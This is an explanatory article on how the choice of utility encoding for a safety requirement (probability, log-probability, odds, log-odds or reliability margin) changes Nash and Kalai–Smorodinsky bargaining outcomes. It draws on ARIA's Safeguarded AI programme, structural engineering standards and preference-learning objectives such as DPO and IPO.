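# How Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining outcomes depend on the way a safety requirement is turned into a utility

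## The bargaining problem, its two best-known solutions, and safety requirements

A bargaining problem is a situation in which two or more parties can all gain from an agreement but prefer different ones. For example, a buyer and a seller face a bargaining problem when both would profit from a sale at any price between £80 and £100. Bargaining theory, a branch of game theory, studies rules, called bargaining solutions, that pick one of the possible agreements. The two best known are John Nash's, from 1950, and Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky's, from 1975.

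Both solutions compute a compromise from the utility each party assigns to every possible agreement. Suppose one party wants a system to be safe. A safety requirement is a condition on the system's behaviour that each run either meets or violates, such as a robot staying out of a marked zone. A policy, meaning a way of running the system, meets the requirement with some probability p, its satisfaction probability. To bargain over policies, the parties must first turn p into a utility. They can do this in many ways, such as using p itself, its logarithm or the odds p/(1 − p), all of which rank the policies identically. The function that turns p into a utility is called the encoding, and two encodings can lead the same bargaining solution to different policies.

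### The problem in terms of utilities

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considered two people who can collaborate in more than one way, where neither can affect the other without the other's consent. He idealised them as highly rational, equally good at bargaining, and fully aware of each other's tastes.

Every possible agreement gives a pair of utilities (u₁, u₂), one for each party, and these pairs form the feasible set. The disagreement point (d₁, d₂) gives the parties' utilities if they do not agree. Either party can cause disagreement by refusing, but any other outcome needs the consent of both. The frontier consists of the agreements at which neither party can gain without the other losing. The ideal point (m₁, m₂) gives the highest utility each party could get while the other gets at least its disagreement utility. It is usually not feasible, because the same agreement is seldom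 best for both parties.

The theory also assumes that the feasible set is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. This assumption relies on lotteries over policies, which choose the policy to run at random, with stated probabilities. If the parties can agree on policy A or on policy B, they can also agree to toss a coin between them. If each party values the coin toss at its expected utility, the result lies halfway between the points for A and B. Convexity therefore requires that the parties be willing to randomise and that their utilities can meaningfully be averaged.

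Nash meant the solution to describe what two rational people would settle on. In the survey *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, Kıbrıs (2008) also describes a second reading, in which a solution is a recommendation, much like an arbitrator's. A developer who has to settle a dispute between a safety team and a customer is closer to the arbitrator. On either reading, two disputes with the same feasible set and the same disagreement point get the same solution, however different they are physically, and critics have long objected to this. Once someone has written down the utilities, the robot and its marked zone are no longer part of the problem, so anything about a safety requirement that is supposed to affect the solution has to be reflected in those utilities.

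### Nash's product

Nash did not begin with a formula. He wrote down conditions that a reasonable solution should satisfy and showed that only one solution satisfies them all. In the form that Kıbrıs gives, there are four:

- Efficiency: the solution lies on the frontier.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same after the parties swap places, they get equal utilities.
- Scale invariance: changing the zero point or the unit of a party's utility does not change the agreement.
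- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some agreements drop out of the feasible set but the chosen one remains, it is still the choice.

The Nash solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over disagreement,

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂),

among agreements that leave neither party worse off than disagreement.

Nash's example is a barter between Bill and Jack, who own nine small objects between them and value them differently. The product of their gains is largest when Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 on his scale and Jack gains 5 on his, for a product of 60. These numbers don't show that Bill did better, because the unit of each scale is arbitrary. If Jack had used units a tenth the size, his gain would be 50 and the product 600, but the same swap would still give the largest product.

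The short proof that the four conditions lead to the product uses this freedom to rescale. We can choose zeros and units so that disagreement is (0, 0) and the product-maximising agreement is (1, 1). Then no feasible pair adds up to more than 2, because if one did, a lottery giving it a small probability and (1, 1) the rest would have a product above 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a symmetric region whose frontier is the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. In that region, efficiency and symmetry leave only (1, 1). By independence of irrelevant alternatives, (1, 1) is also the solution for the original set.

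### Kalai and Smorodinsky's equal fractions

The most disputed condition is independence of irrelevant alternatives. In a small example of what can go wrong, disagreement gives the parties utilities of (0, 0), and they can reach (1, 0), (0.75, 0.75), (0, 1) and any lottery over these. The Nash solution is (0.75, 0.75). Then a new agreement worth (1, 0.7) becomes available. At every utility level for the first party, the second party can now get at least as much as before, and at almost all levels it can get more. Yet the Nash solution moves to (1, 0.7), so the second party's utility falls from 0.75 to 0.7.

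Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, gave a different set of four axioms, which again single out one solution. They kept efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance, and put a monotonicity condition in place of independence of irrelevant alternatives. If the feasible set grows while the other party's ideal utility stays where it was, a party must not lose. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the frontier agreement at which both parties get the same fraction of their greatest possible gain:

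(u₁ − d₁)/(m₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂)/(m₂ − d₂).

On a graph, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the point where the straight line from the disagreement point to the ideal point meets the frontier. In the example above, both parties go from 0.75 to about 0.77 when the new agreement becomes available.

The two solutions often differ. The lecture notes *Bargaining* give an example in which the disagreement utilities are 15/7 (about 2.14) and 2, and the frontier is the straight line from (3, 4) to (5, 2), along which the utilities add up to 7. The Nash solution is (25/7, 24/7), or roughly (3.57, 3.43), so each party gains 10/7. It would be the same if the line continued beyond (3, 4) and offered the second party more, because those extra agreements are "irrelevant" in Nash's sense. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does depend on where the line ends. The first party could gain at most 20/7 and the second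 at most 2, and giving each the same fraction of its maximum leads to about (3.82, 3.18). The second party gets less than under the Nash solution because its maximum gain is smaller.

Here too the uniqueness proof begins by rescaling utilities, so that disagreement is (0, 0) and the ideal point is (1, 1). The agreement that gives both parties the same fraction of their ideal gains is then some pair (x, x). In the smaller, symmetric problem that contains only (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (x, x) and lotteries over them, efficiency and symmetry select (x, x). Restoring the missing agreements leaves both ideal utilities at 1, so by monotonicity neither party may lose. Since (x, x) is on the frontier, neither can gain without the other losing, so the solution is still (x, x).

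### Why the zero and the unit drop out

Changing the zero point and unit of a utility u means replacing it with au + b, where a > 0. This positive affine transformation does not change the outcome that the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution selects, and the proof takes two lines for each solution.

If u₁ is replaced by a₁u₁ + b₁ and u₂ by a₂u₂ + b₂, the disagreement utilities change in the same way, so b₁ and b₂ cancel in the gains. The Nash product becomes a₁a₂(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂), which is a positive constant times the old product, so the same agreement maximises it.

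In the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the ideal utilities change in the same way, so the first party's fraction becomes a₁(u₁ − d₁)/[a₁(m₁ − d₁)], and a₁ cancels. Both parties' fractions are therefore unchanged at every agreement, and the same agreements remain on the frontier, so the same agreement equalises the fractions.

Not every solution passes this test. In Kıbrıs's running example, the European Union and a candidate country bargain over a tariff between 0 and 1, and the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both set it at 1/2. Doubling all of the Union's utilities does not change either result, but it moves the egalitarian solution, which gives both parties the same absolute gain, to a tariff of 2/3.

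Nash wanted the invariance because the zero and unit of each person's utility scale are arbitrary. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown that a person whose preferences over lotteries satisfy a few conditions behaves like someone maximising the expected value of a numerical utility. To find the numbers, one can assign the worst outcome utility 0 and the best utility 1. If the person is indifferent between a middling outcome for certain and a 70% chance of the best with a 30% chance of the worst, the middling outcome has utility 0.7. But the person's preferences don't determine the 0 and the 1. One could use 32 and 212 instead, just as Fahrenheit serves as well as Celsius. A solution that depended on this choice would depend on something unrelated to the person. Nash did not list the invariance as a numbered axiom in the 1950 paper. He set both disagreement utilities to zero, noted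 that each scale could still be multiplied by a positive number, and used that freedom in the proof.

Without a fixed zero and unit, it is still possible to compare differences in a party's utility, such as whether its step from A to B is twice as large as its step from B to C. *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake*, an essay from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, describes the Nash solution as sorting utility functions into classes whose members differ only in zero and unit. Replacing a utility function changes the outcome if the new function comes from a different class, but not if it comes from the same one. The satisfaction probability and its logarithm belong to different classes.

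This is appropriate for people with von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, because different classes of utility functions represent different attitudes to risk. It is harder to justify for a safety requirement, because an engineer who uses the logarithm of p as the safety party's utility has usually not asked that party about its preferences over lotteries.

### Bargaining over acceptable risk

The question has some practical urgency because the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research, has asked for bargaining solutions of this kind. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme set out to build "gatekeepers", AI systems that check other AI systems against a mathematical model of the world and a formal safety specification. Somebody has to decide what the specification requires and how much risk is acceptable, and the people affected will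 not all want the same thing.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), published in October, is a call for proposals on this side of the work. It offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams for up to 18 months. Its list of open problems included "quantitative bargaining solutions" for stakeholders whose goals and risk tolerances cannot be reconciled. One approach ARIA suggested was to combine several "reach-avoid" specifications (reach this state, stay out of that one) into a single function that scores a system's whole trajectory. The other was to use reinforcement learning to explore the frontier and find a policy that implements the bargaining solution. Both approaches need numbers for how well a policy serves each stakeholder. In its list of problems, ARIA did not specify which bargaining solution to use or how to derive those numbers from a specification.

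The programme has since changed direction. By May 2026, when its director, Nora Ammann, set out a second version of its thesis in *Safeguarded AI*, international agreement on gatekeepers looked less likely, and ARIA had moved £18 million from training models towards tools for mathematical modelling and verification. Ammann still asks for quantitative bargaining solutions, and adds that they should cover cases where information about people's risk attitudes is partial or uncertain.

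That addition matters because, in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, a party's attitude to risk determines everything about its utility function except the zero and the unit. The shape of that function affects the bargaining outcome. In Kıbrıs's tariff example, a candidate country whose utility equals the tariff gets a tariff of 1/2 under both solutions. If its utility is instead the square root of the tariff, it gets 1/3 under Nash's solution and 0.38 under Kalai and Smorodinsky's. If the risk attitudes are only partly known, the right encoding is also only partly known, and a bargaining solution cannot be applied without some further rule.

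ARIA funds a project on this subject, "Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems: A Social Choice Approach", led by Markus Brill. Its members come mostly from social choice theory, the study of rules for combining many people's preferences. Four 2026 papers by team members and their co-authors give a fair idea of how the team handles requirements.

In *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026) look for a lottery over versions of a system that every stakeholder accepts. Each stakeholder has a "scalar yardstick", which may be a utility, a safety score or an inverted risk score, and accepts a lottery if its expected score reaches a personal threshold. They assume von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. They don't specify which yardstick a stakeholder with a given requirement should have, and they don't need to, because their algorithm receives only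 yes-or-no answers from stakeholders.

The problem is harder when requirements conflict. *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries* (Teh and Goldberg, 2026) describes a chatbot with two versions. The strict version gives harmful replies to 0.2% of risky prompts and refuses 12% of harmless requests, while the lenient version has rates of 1% and 2%. A regulator who caps harmful replies at 0.3% needs at least 87.5% of conversations to go to the strict version, but a hospital that caps refusals at 9% will accept at most 70%. No mixture satisfies both, so at least one requirement must be relaxed or violated. The expected-score model is exact for requirements on average rates like these, because a mixture's rate is the weighted average of the versions' rates. Using the rate itself as the utility is the closest the four papers come to an answer on how to convert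 a safety requirement, and it is the start of an argument that plain probability is the correct utility. But a stakeholder's answers to membership queries determine its scores only up to a positive affine transformation, so Teh and Goldberg set the worst version to 0 and the best to 1 before discussing margins.

In a companion paper, *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, Teh and Goldberg (2026) measure how badly a lottery misses each requirement. They note that a raw shortfall from a threshold "has no meaning on its own", because multiplying a stakeholder's scores and threshold by the same positive number changes the shortfall but not which lotteries meet the requirement. They instead use a geometric distance in the space of lotteries. This addresses the same concern that Nash had, and to the same extent. It removes the effect of the scores' zero and unit, but not the difference between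 a score based on log-probabilities and one based on probabilities.

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the difficulty. It too gives each person a utility function and an approval threshold as part of the problem, but it does not model bargaining in Nash's sense. Its main rules for deciding which options society should accept use only people's rankings and approvals, so they do not depend on how far apart two utilities are.

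The project has not yet settled how a requirement becomes a utility. Its papers either start from scores that stakeholders already have or use rules that need little more than an ordering. That is a reasonable way to divide the work, but anyone applying Nash's product or Kalai–Smorodinsky's equal fractions to a safety requirement would first have to turn that requirement into a utility.

### A straight-line example

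The smallest case that shows the problem has two bargainers. The safety party cares only about whether the system meets the requirement, and the operator cares only about output. The available policies run from reckless to cautious, and caution costs output at a constant rate: a policy with satisfaction probability p produces output 1 − p, as a share of the maximum. If the two do not agree, a fallback system stays in place that meets the requirement in one run out of ten and produces nothing. (No real safety team would sign up to numbers like these. They keep the arithmetic easy.)

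If the safety party's utility is plain probability and the operator's is output, the disagreement point is (0.1, 0) and the frontier is the straight line from (0.1, 0.9) to (1, 0).

The Nash solution maximises

(p − 0.1)(1 − p) = −p² + 1.1p − 0.1.

The slope is 1.1 − 2p, which is zero at p = 0.55. Each party gains 0.45 at that point, so the product of their gains is 0.2025, compared with 0.2 at both p = 0.5 and p = 0.6.

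For the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution one needs the ideal point. The safety party's best agreement is p = 1, which leaves the operator with exactly the zero output of disagreement. The operator's best is p = 0.1, with output 0.9. Each could therefore gain at most 0.9, and equal fractions require

(p − 0.1)/0.9 = (1 − p)/0.9,

which again gives p = 0.55. Each party gets half of its greatest possible gain.

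The two solutions had to coincide here. Scale invariance lets us subtract 0.1 from the safety party's utility, which makes the feasible set a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9). This triangle stays the same when the parties swap places, so efficiency and symmetry alone pick the midpoint of the frontier. The one axiom on which Nash differs from Kalai and Smorodinsky is not needed.

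The answer is still p = 0.55 if the safety party reports its utility in percent, as 100p, or as minus the failure probability q = 1 − p. Using percent changes only the unit, and using −q changes only the zero, since −q = p − 1. If the party uses the logarithm of p, however, the frontier is no longer straight and the triangle loses its symmetry, so the argument for the midpoint no longer applies.

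## Five ways to express one safety requirement as a number

Besides plain probability and its logarithm, engineers and machine-learning researchers use the odds, the log-odds and a margin measured in standard deviations. All five rank policies in the same order, but they differ in slope, which is how fast the utility rises as p rises.

| Encoding | Formula | Range | Slope | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
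| Probability | p | 0 to 1 | 1 | straight |
| Log-probability | ln p | −∞ to 0 | 1/p | concave |
| Odds | p/(1 − p) | 0 to ∞ | 1/(1 − p)² | convex |
| Log-odds | ln[p/(1 − p)] | −∞ to ∞ | 1/[p(1 − p)] | concave below p = 0.5, convex above |
| Margin | Φ⁻¹(p) | −∞ to ∞ | 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) | concave below p = 0.5, convex above |

In the last row, Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below x, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of that function, and φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x. An encoding is concave where each further percentage point of p adds less utility than the one before, and convex where each adds more.

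Log-probability turns products into sums. If n runs are independent, the probability that all n meet the requirement is pⁿ, and its logarithm is n ln p. Equal steps in ln p are equal percentage changes in p, so going from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as much as going from 0.5 to 1. Close to p = 1, ln p is almost exactly p − 1. At p = 0.99, ln p is −0.01005 and p − 1 is −0.01. So if every available policy is very reliable, it makes little difference whether the safety party uses log-probability or plain probability.

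The odds are the number of runs that meet the requirement for each run that violates it. They are 9 at p = 0.9 and 99 at p = 0.99. When p is close to 1, the odds are nearly 1/q, where q is the failure probability, and the log-odds are nearly −ln q, so every tenfold cut in q adds about 2.3 to the log-odds.

The instruction "take the log of the probability" is ambiguous. Taking the logarithm of the success probability p gives ln p, which has a slope of about 1 near p = 1. Taking the logarithm of the failure probability q and reversing the sign gives −ln q, which rises without limit as q approaches 0. The log-odds avoid this ambiguity because switching from success to failure only changes their sign.

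### The margin and the reliability index

Suppose a robot's planned path passes a marked zone at a distance m. Disturbances shift the robot towards or away from the zone by a random amount D, which is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The robot stays out of the zone if m + D is positive, so

p = P(D > −m) = P(D/σ > −m/σ) = Φ(m/σ).

The last step uses the symmetry of the bell curve. Applying the inverse function to both sides gives

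m/σ = Φ⁻¹(p).

A robot that plans to pass 20 cm from the zone, with a standard deviation of 10 cm in its position, has a margin of 2 standard deviations and stays out with probability 0.977. If the standard deviation is the same for every policy, the margin in centimetres and the margin in standard deviations differ only in their unit, which affects neither bargaining solution.

Structural engineers express a safety requirement as a reliability index, β. In *EN 1990* (2002), the European standard that sets out the basis of structural design, a structure survives if its resistance R exceeds the effect E of the loads on it. If the difference R − E is normally distributed, β is its mean divided by its standard deviation, and the failure probability is Φ(−β). The standard's conversion table pairs failure probabilities of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 with indices of 1.28, 2.32 and 3.09. Each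 tenfold cut in the failure probability adds less to β than the one before. The cut from 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million adds only 0.45 to β, but it adds about 2.3 to the log-odds, as other tenfold cuts do.

When R − E is not normal, engineers can still report β as a conventional measure. *Annex C* of the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS) model code defines β as Φ⁻¹ of the survival probability. β then always encodes p, but it may no longer equal the mean clearance measured in standard deviations.

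For a 50-year period, the standard recommends a minimum index β of 3.3 for buildings such as greenhouses, 3.8 for offices and 4.3 for concert halls. The steps in β are equal, but the failure probability falls from about 1 in 2,100 to 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 117,000, so the first step prevents more than six times as many failures as the second.

Engineers do not necessarily value the two steps equally. The targets in JCSS's *Target Reliability* come from cost–benefit analysis, and they vary with the consequences of failure and the cost of making the structure safer. Such an analysis normally multiplies the cost of a failure by its probability, so engineers can use β to report reliability without using it to measure what reliability is worth. *EN 1990* also warns that its failure probabilities are notional values for calibrating codes and comparing structures. Actual failure rates depend heavily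 on human error, which the calculation leaves out.

### Comparing two improvements

Suppose one design change would raise the satisfaction probability from 0.50 to 0.60, and another would raise it from 0.90 to 0.99.

| Encoding | Gain from 0.50 to 0.60 | Gain from 0.90 to 0.99 | Second gain ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Log-probability | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Odds | 0.5 | 90 | 180 |
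| Log-odds | 0.41 | 2.40 | 5.9 |
| Margin | 0.25 | 1.04 | 4.1 |

Each scale has its own arbitrary unit, so only the ratios in the last column are comparable across rows. The first improvement is larger than the second under probability and log-probability, and smaller under the other three.

Log-probability gives more weight than plain probability to improving a bad system, while the odds give almost all the weight to improving an already good one. The log-odds and the margin give fairly similar weights over this range, but they differ more as failures become rarer. Both bargaining solutions depend on the sizes of gains, so changing the ratios between those gains can change the policy they select.

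### The end points

Log-probability has no finite value at p = 0, and the odds have no finite value at p = 1. The log-odds and the margin have no finite value at either p = 0 or p = 1.

If the requirement is certain to fail when the parties disagree, a safety party with log-probability utility has a disagreement utility of minus infinity, so its gain from an agreement is not finite. If some policy meets the requirement with certainty, a safety party that uses the odds has no finite ideal utility. The straight-line example has this second problem because its frontier extends to p = 1. Using the odds, the log-odds or the margin there would require a cap below 1 on the satisfaction probability that any available policy reaches.

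Real systems presumably have such a cap, but it is hard to measure. A system with a true satisfaction probability of 0.98 will complete 100 independent test runs without a violation about 13% of the time, giving an observed success rate of exactly 1. A common fix is to replace 1 with a number just below it. But the log-odds are 6.9 at 0.999 and 13.8 at 0.999999, so choosing the second number instead of the first doubles the utility of the best policy.

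### When a margin adds information

When the disturbances are normal, the ratio m/σ is an encoding of p, but the average margin m alone is not necessarily one. Suppose the margin is normally distributed, with a mean of 2 metres and a standard deviation of 3 metres under policy A, and a mean and standard deviation of 1 metre under policy B. Policy A keeps the robot further from the zone on average, but its margin varies more, so its satisfaction probability is only Φ(2/3) ≈ 0.75, compared with Φ(1) ≈ 0.84 for policy B.

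A party that goes by the average margin prefers A, and a party that goes by the satisfaction probability p prefers B. No increasing function of p could rank A above B, so the average margin does not encode the requirement. Any score that differs between two policies with the same p fails in the same way, because it must depend on something other than p. If A's mean margin were 3 metres, for example, both policies would have a p of 0.84, but A's average margin would be 3 metres and B's would be 1 metre.

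That information may be useful because p does not, for example, distinguish a robot that clips the edge of the zone from one that drives across it. The robot goes more than a metre into the zone in 16% of runs under the original policy A and in 2% under policy B. Someone who worries about deep incursions should include them explicitly in the utility, because the average margin would favour the wrong policy here. But that changes what the party cares about, which is a different step from choosing a scale for the same concern.

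Dividing by the standard deviation restores the ranking by p in this example only because both margins are normal. JCSS warns that reliability results can be very sensitive to the tail of the assumed distribution. If large disturbances are more common than under a normal distribution, a system with a margin of four standard deviations can fail far more often than Φ(−4), which is about 1 run in 32,000.

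### Probability bounds and Bradley–Terry rewards

Formal specifications often state requirements in plain probability. Ammann describes specifications as claims in probabilistic temporal logic, a formal language for describing how a system behaves over time. One example is an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. If doing nothing has a fixed harm probability q₀, it does not matter here whether "relative" means q − q₀ or q/q₀, because each differs from q only in its zero point or unit.

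The parties can set a safety bound without choosing an encoding. For example, the policies with a failure probability of at most 0.001 are exactly those whose log-odds of success are at least 6.9. The encoding matters once the parties have to say how much extra safety beyond the bound is worth, or how much output they would give up for it.

The Bradley–Terry model, which many developers use to learn from people's choices between two answers, uses log-odds. It gives each answer y a reward r(y) and assumes that the log-odds of a person preferring y to y′ are r(y) − r(y′). The log-odds of preferring A to C are therefore the log-odds of preferring A to B plus those of preferring B to C. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) gives an example in which people prefer A to B with probability 0.6 and B to C with probability 0.7. The log-odds are 0.41 and 0.85, which add up to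 about 1.25, so the model implies that people prefer A to C with probability 0.78. Real preferences may not add up in this way.

### Probability and log-odds in training language models

Azar, Rowland and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) treated probability and log-odds as two settings of one function, Ψ. Their paper, *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, studies how developers train a language model on human comparisons. The general objective is the average of Ψ(p) minus a penalty, with strength τ, for moving away from a reference model. Here p is the probability that people prefer the model's answer to a comparison answer, and Ψ can be any function that never decreases.

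If Ψ is the log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the best policy is the same as for two standard methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). RLHF fits a reward model to the comparisons and then trains the language model to earn high rewards, while DPO skips the reward model. If Ψ leaves the probability unchanged, the result is what Azar and colleagues called identity preference optimisation (IPO).

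They objected that a small increase in probability near certainty counts as much on a log-odds scale as a much larger one near 50%. For example, going from 0.90 to 0.99 multiplies the odds by 11, and so does going from 0.50 to 0.917.

Log-odds and IPO differ most when a preference is certain. Suppose there are two possible answers, the reference model gives each a probability of one half, and people always prefer the first. The log-odds of that preference are infinite, so the best policy under log-odds always gives the first answer, however large the penalty. Under IPO, each answer's score is its average probability of beating an answer drawn with equal probability from the two. A tie with itself counts as one half, so the scores are 3/4 and 1/4. Because IPO's utility is bounded, the penalty still affects the best policy, which gives the first answer with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.5/τ)). This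 is 99% at τ = 0.1, 62% at τ = 1 and 51% at τ = 10.

Small samples can easily produce infinite log-odds. If people prefer one answer 80% of the time, three independent comparisons will all favour it about half the time, giving an observed preference of 100%. Azar and colleagues argued that this affects RLHF less in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps the rewards finite. In simulations with three possible answers, when one answer had won all its comparisons, DPO settled on a single answer at every penalty strength. IPO stayed near the reference model when the penalty was strong.

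They also reported a case with four answers in which the two methods favoured different ones. The fourth answer beat each of the others 75% of the time. The first beat the second 99% of the time but lost to the third and fourth 75% of the time. IPO chose the fourth answer and DPO the first, which the researchers attributed to the 99% figure. The encoding alone does not explain this result, because the log-odds averaged over all four comparison answers also favour the fourth, by 0.82 to 0.60. The first answer would have the higher average log-odds only if it beat the second more than about 99.6% of the time. Its average winning probability would still be only about 0.50, compared with 0.69 for the fourth. The two encodings can therefore disagree about the best answer, although they agree in the reported case.

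Later work cast doubt on plain probability as a fix. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objected that IPO's training loss controls the ratio between two answers' probabilities, not how close each one stays to the reference model, so the penalty for moving away from that model can fail under IPO as well when there are too few comparisons. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) proved that no fixed way of sampling comparison answers guarantees that IPO will rank an answer first when it beats every other answer head to head. An answer's average probability of winning depends on which answers it is compared with. The paper also found that repeated rounds of training on a model's own answers can oscillate or collapse onto a few answers, and that DPO has similar problems.

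Zhang and Ranganath compared log-probability, log-odds and plain probability on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used two datasets, four penalty strengths and three ways of estimating preferences. None of the three functions was consistently best. In one setting, plain probability produced answers that beat the original model's answers 67% of the time, compared with 44% for log-odds. In another setting on the same dataset, log-odds reached 67% and plain probability 54%. The quality of the optimisation predicted the results better than the choice of function did.

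IPO did not displace DPO either. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (August 2026) still treated DPO's logistic loss as the classical objective and listed IPO among its variants.

The same choice of encoding arises in training models to reason, where p is the probability of answering a question correctly. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that several popular algorithms maximise different increasing functions of p. The basic version of REINFORCE maximises p itself. Training only on the model's correct answers comes close to maximising ln p. GRPO, which divides each update by the standard deviation of the rewards, comes close to maximising the arcsine of √p, and dividing by the variance instead comes close to maximising the log-odds. On the arcsine scale, the improvement from 0.90 to 0.99 is about 2.2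 times as large as the one from 0.50 to 0.60, a ratio between those for plain probability and the margin.

There can be practical reasons to prefer one of these functions. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that a plain-probability reward produces no learning when the model starts with almost no chance of success. The slope of ln p is 1/p, so log-probability gives a much stronger training signal when p is small. This advantage helps training get started, but it doesn't determine how much a correct answer is worth.

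Davis and Recht saw no reason to prefer any of the functions to plain probability. With only one question, the choice of function doesn't change the best policy, because every increasing function of p has its maximum at the same place. The same is true with many questions if the model can learn to answer all of them perfectly. The choice matters only when the model has to give up accuracy on one question to gain it on another. Two bargainers on a frontier always face such a trade-off.

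## How the Nash solution moves when the encoding changes

Suppose the safety party's utility is f(p), where f is one of the five encodings, and the fallback system that stays in place after a disagreement meets the requirement with probability d. The operator's gain over disagreement is g(p), which falls as p rises. The Nash solution is the policy that maximises

[f(p) − f(d)] × g(p).

The logarithm of this product peaks at the same policy, and its slope there is zero:

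f′(p)/[f(p) − f(d)] + g′(p)/g(p) = 0.

Moving the second term to the right and inverting both sides gives

[f(p) − f(d)]/f′(p) = g(p)/[−g′(p)].

The left side is the safety party's gain over disagreement divided by its marginal utility. Economists call this ratio the party's fear of ruin, written F(p) here. The right side is the operator's fear of ruin. The encoding affects the Nash solution only through F. Changing the zero or the unit of f leaves F unchanged.

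### What fear of ruin measures

The idea of fear of ruin comes from Aumann and Kurz (1977), in *Power and Taxes*, which studies how a majority sets taxes when each citizen keeps a basic right that stops the majority from simply taking their income. Foncel and Treich (2005), in *Fear of Ruin*, explain it through insurance. A person with a small chance of losing everything will pay roughly that chance times their fear of ruin to remove the risk. If they have £10,000 and their utility is proportional to money, their fear of ruin is £10,000, and they would pay about £10 to remove a risk of 1 in 1,000. If their utility is the square root of money, their fear of ruin is £20,000, and they would pay about £20.

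In bargaining, the ruin is a breakdown of the talks. Suppose the parties are about to agree on p, and the safety party considers holding out for p + ε, with a probability r that the talks collapse. Holding out is worthwhile if

(1 − r)[f(p + ε) − f(d)] > f(p) − f(d).

For small ε, this means r must be below about ε/F(p), so a party with a large fear of ruin will run only a small risk of breakdown to improve the deal.

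In the straight-line example, where d = 0.1 and the operator's output is 1 − p, a safety party that uses plain probability has a fear of ruin of 0.45 at p = 0.55. It would accept up to a 2.2% chance of breakdown to raise p by one percentage point. The operator would accept the same chance to lower p by one point, so 0.55 is the Nash solution. If the safety party uses log-probability instead, its fear of ruin at p = 0.55 is 0.94, and it would accept only a 1.1% chance. The Nash solution then moves to p = 0.413, where each side would accept a 1.7% chance.

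### The straight-line example under all five encodings

The operator's output falls by one unit for each unit of p, so its fear of ruin is 1 − p and the Nash condition is F(p) = 1 − p. In the table, logit p is the log-odds, β is the margin, and β_d is the margin at disagreement.

| Encoding | Fear of ruin F(p) | Nash solution for p | Operator's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | p − d | 0.55 | 0.45 |
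| Log-probability | p ln(p/d) | 0.413 | 0.587 |
| Odds | (p − d)(1 − p)/(1 − d) | as high as possible | almost 0 |
| Log-odds | p(1 − p)(logit p − logit d) | 0.476 | 0.524 |
| Margin | φ(β)(β − β_d) | 0.494 | 0.506 |

The policies, the fallback and the operator are the same in every row. The system violates the requirement in 59% of runs under log-probability, compared with 45% under plain probability.

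With the odds, the product of the gains is

[p/(1 − p) − 1/9] × (1 − p) = (10p − 1)/9,

which rises in a straight line all the way to p = 1. As the operator's output shrinks towards zero, the safety party's odds grow fast enough to more than make up for it. There is no maximum at p = 1 itself, because the odds are infinite there. If a cap limits p to 0.999, the Nash solution is the cap, and the operator keeps a thousandth of the maximum output.

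The log-probability result depends heavily on how bad disagreement is. If the fallback met the requirement in 1 run out of 100 instead of 1 in 10, the solution would drop from 0.413 to 0.24, and at 1 in 1,000 it would drop to 0.16. Under plain probability the solution is (1 + d)/2, which stays just above one half in both cases. As d approaches 0, ln d falls without limit, so a safety party that uses log-probability will accept almost any agreement to avoid a breakdown.

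All these figures assume that the parties choose a single policy rather than a lottery over policies. Nash's axioms require a convex feasible set, but the utilities from single policies do not form one when safety is encoded as the odds, the log-odds or the margin. Maximizing the product still selects a policy, but the axioms no longer single out that rule. Allowing lotteries could change the answer.

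### Why a concave encoding never helps

The safety party gets less when its utility is log-probability, a concave function of p, than when it is plain probability, and more when it is the odds, a convex function of p. Both results are instances of a general theorem that, under the Nash solution, a concave re-encoding of one party's utility never helps that party and a convex one never hurts it.

The proof compares the party's gains before and after. Let the old utility be f and the new one k(f), where k is increasing and concave, and let p* be the old Nash solution. The new gain at any policy p is the old gain multiplied by

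R(p) = [k(f(p)) − k(f(d))]/[f(p) − f(d)].

R(p) is the slope of the line joining the points on the graph of k at disagreement and at p. Because k is concave, this slope never increases as p rises. For any p above p*, neither the old product nor R is larger than at p*. The new product is the old one times R, so it is no larger than at p* either, and the re-encoding cannot raise p. If k is convex, R never decreases as p rises, and the same argument shows that the re-encoding cannot lower p.

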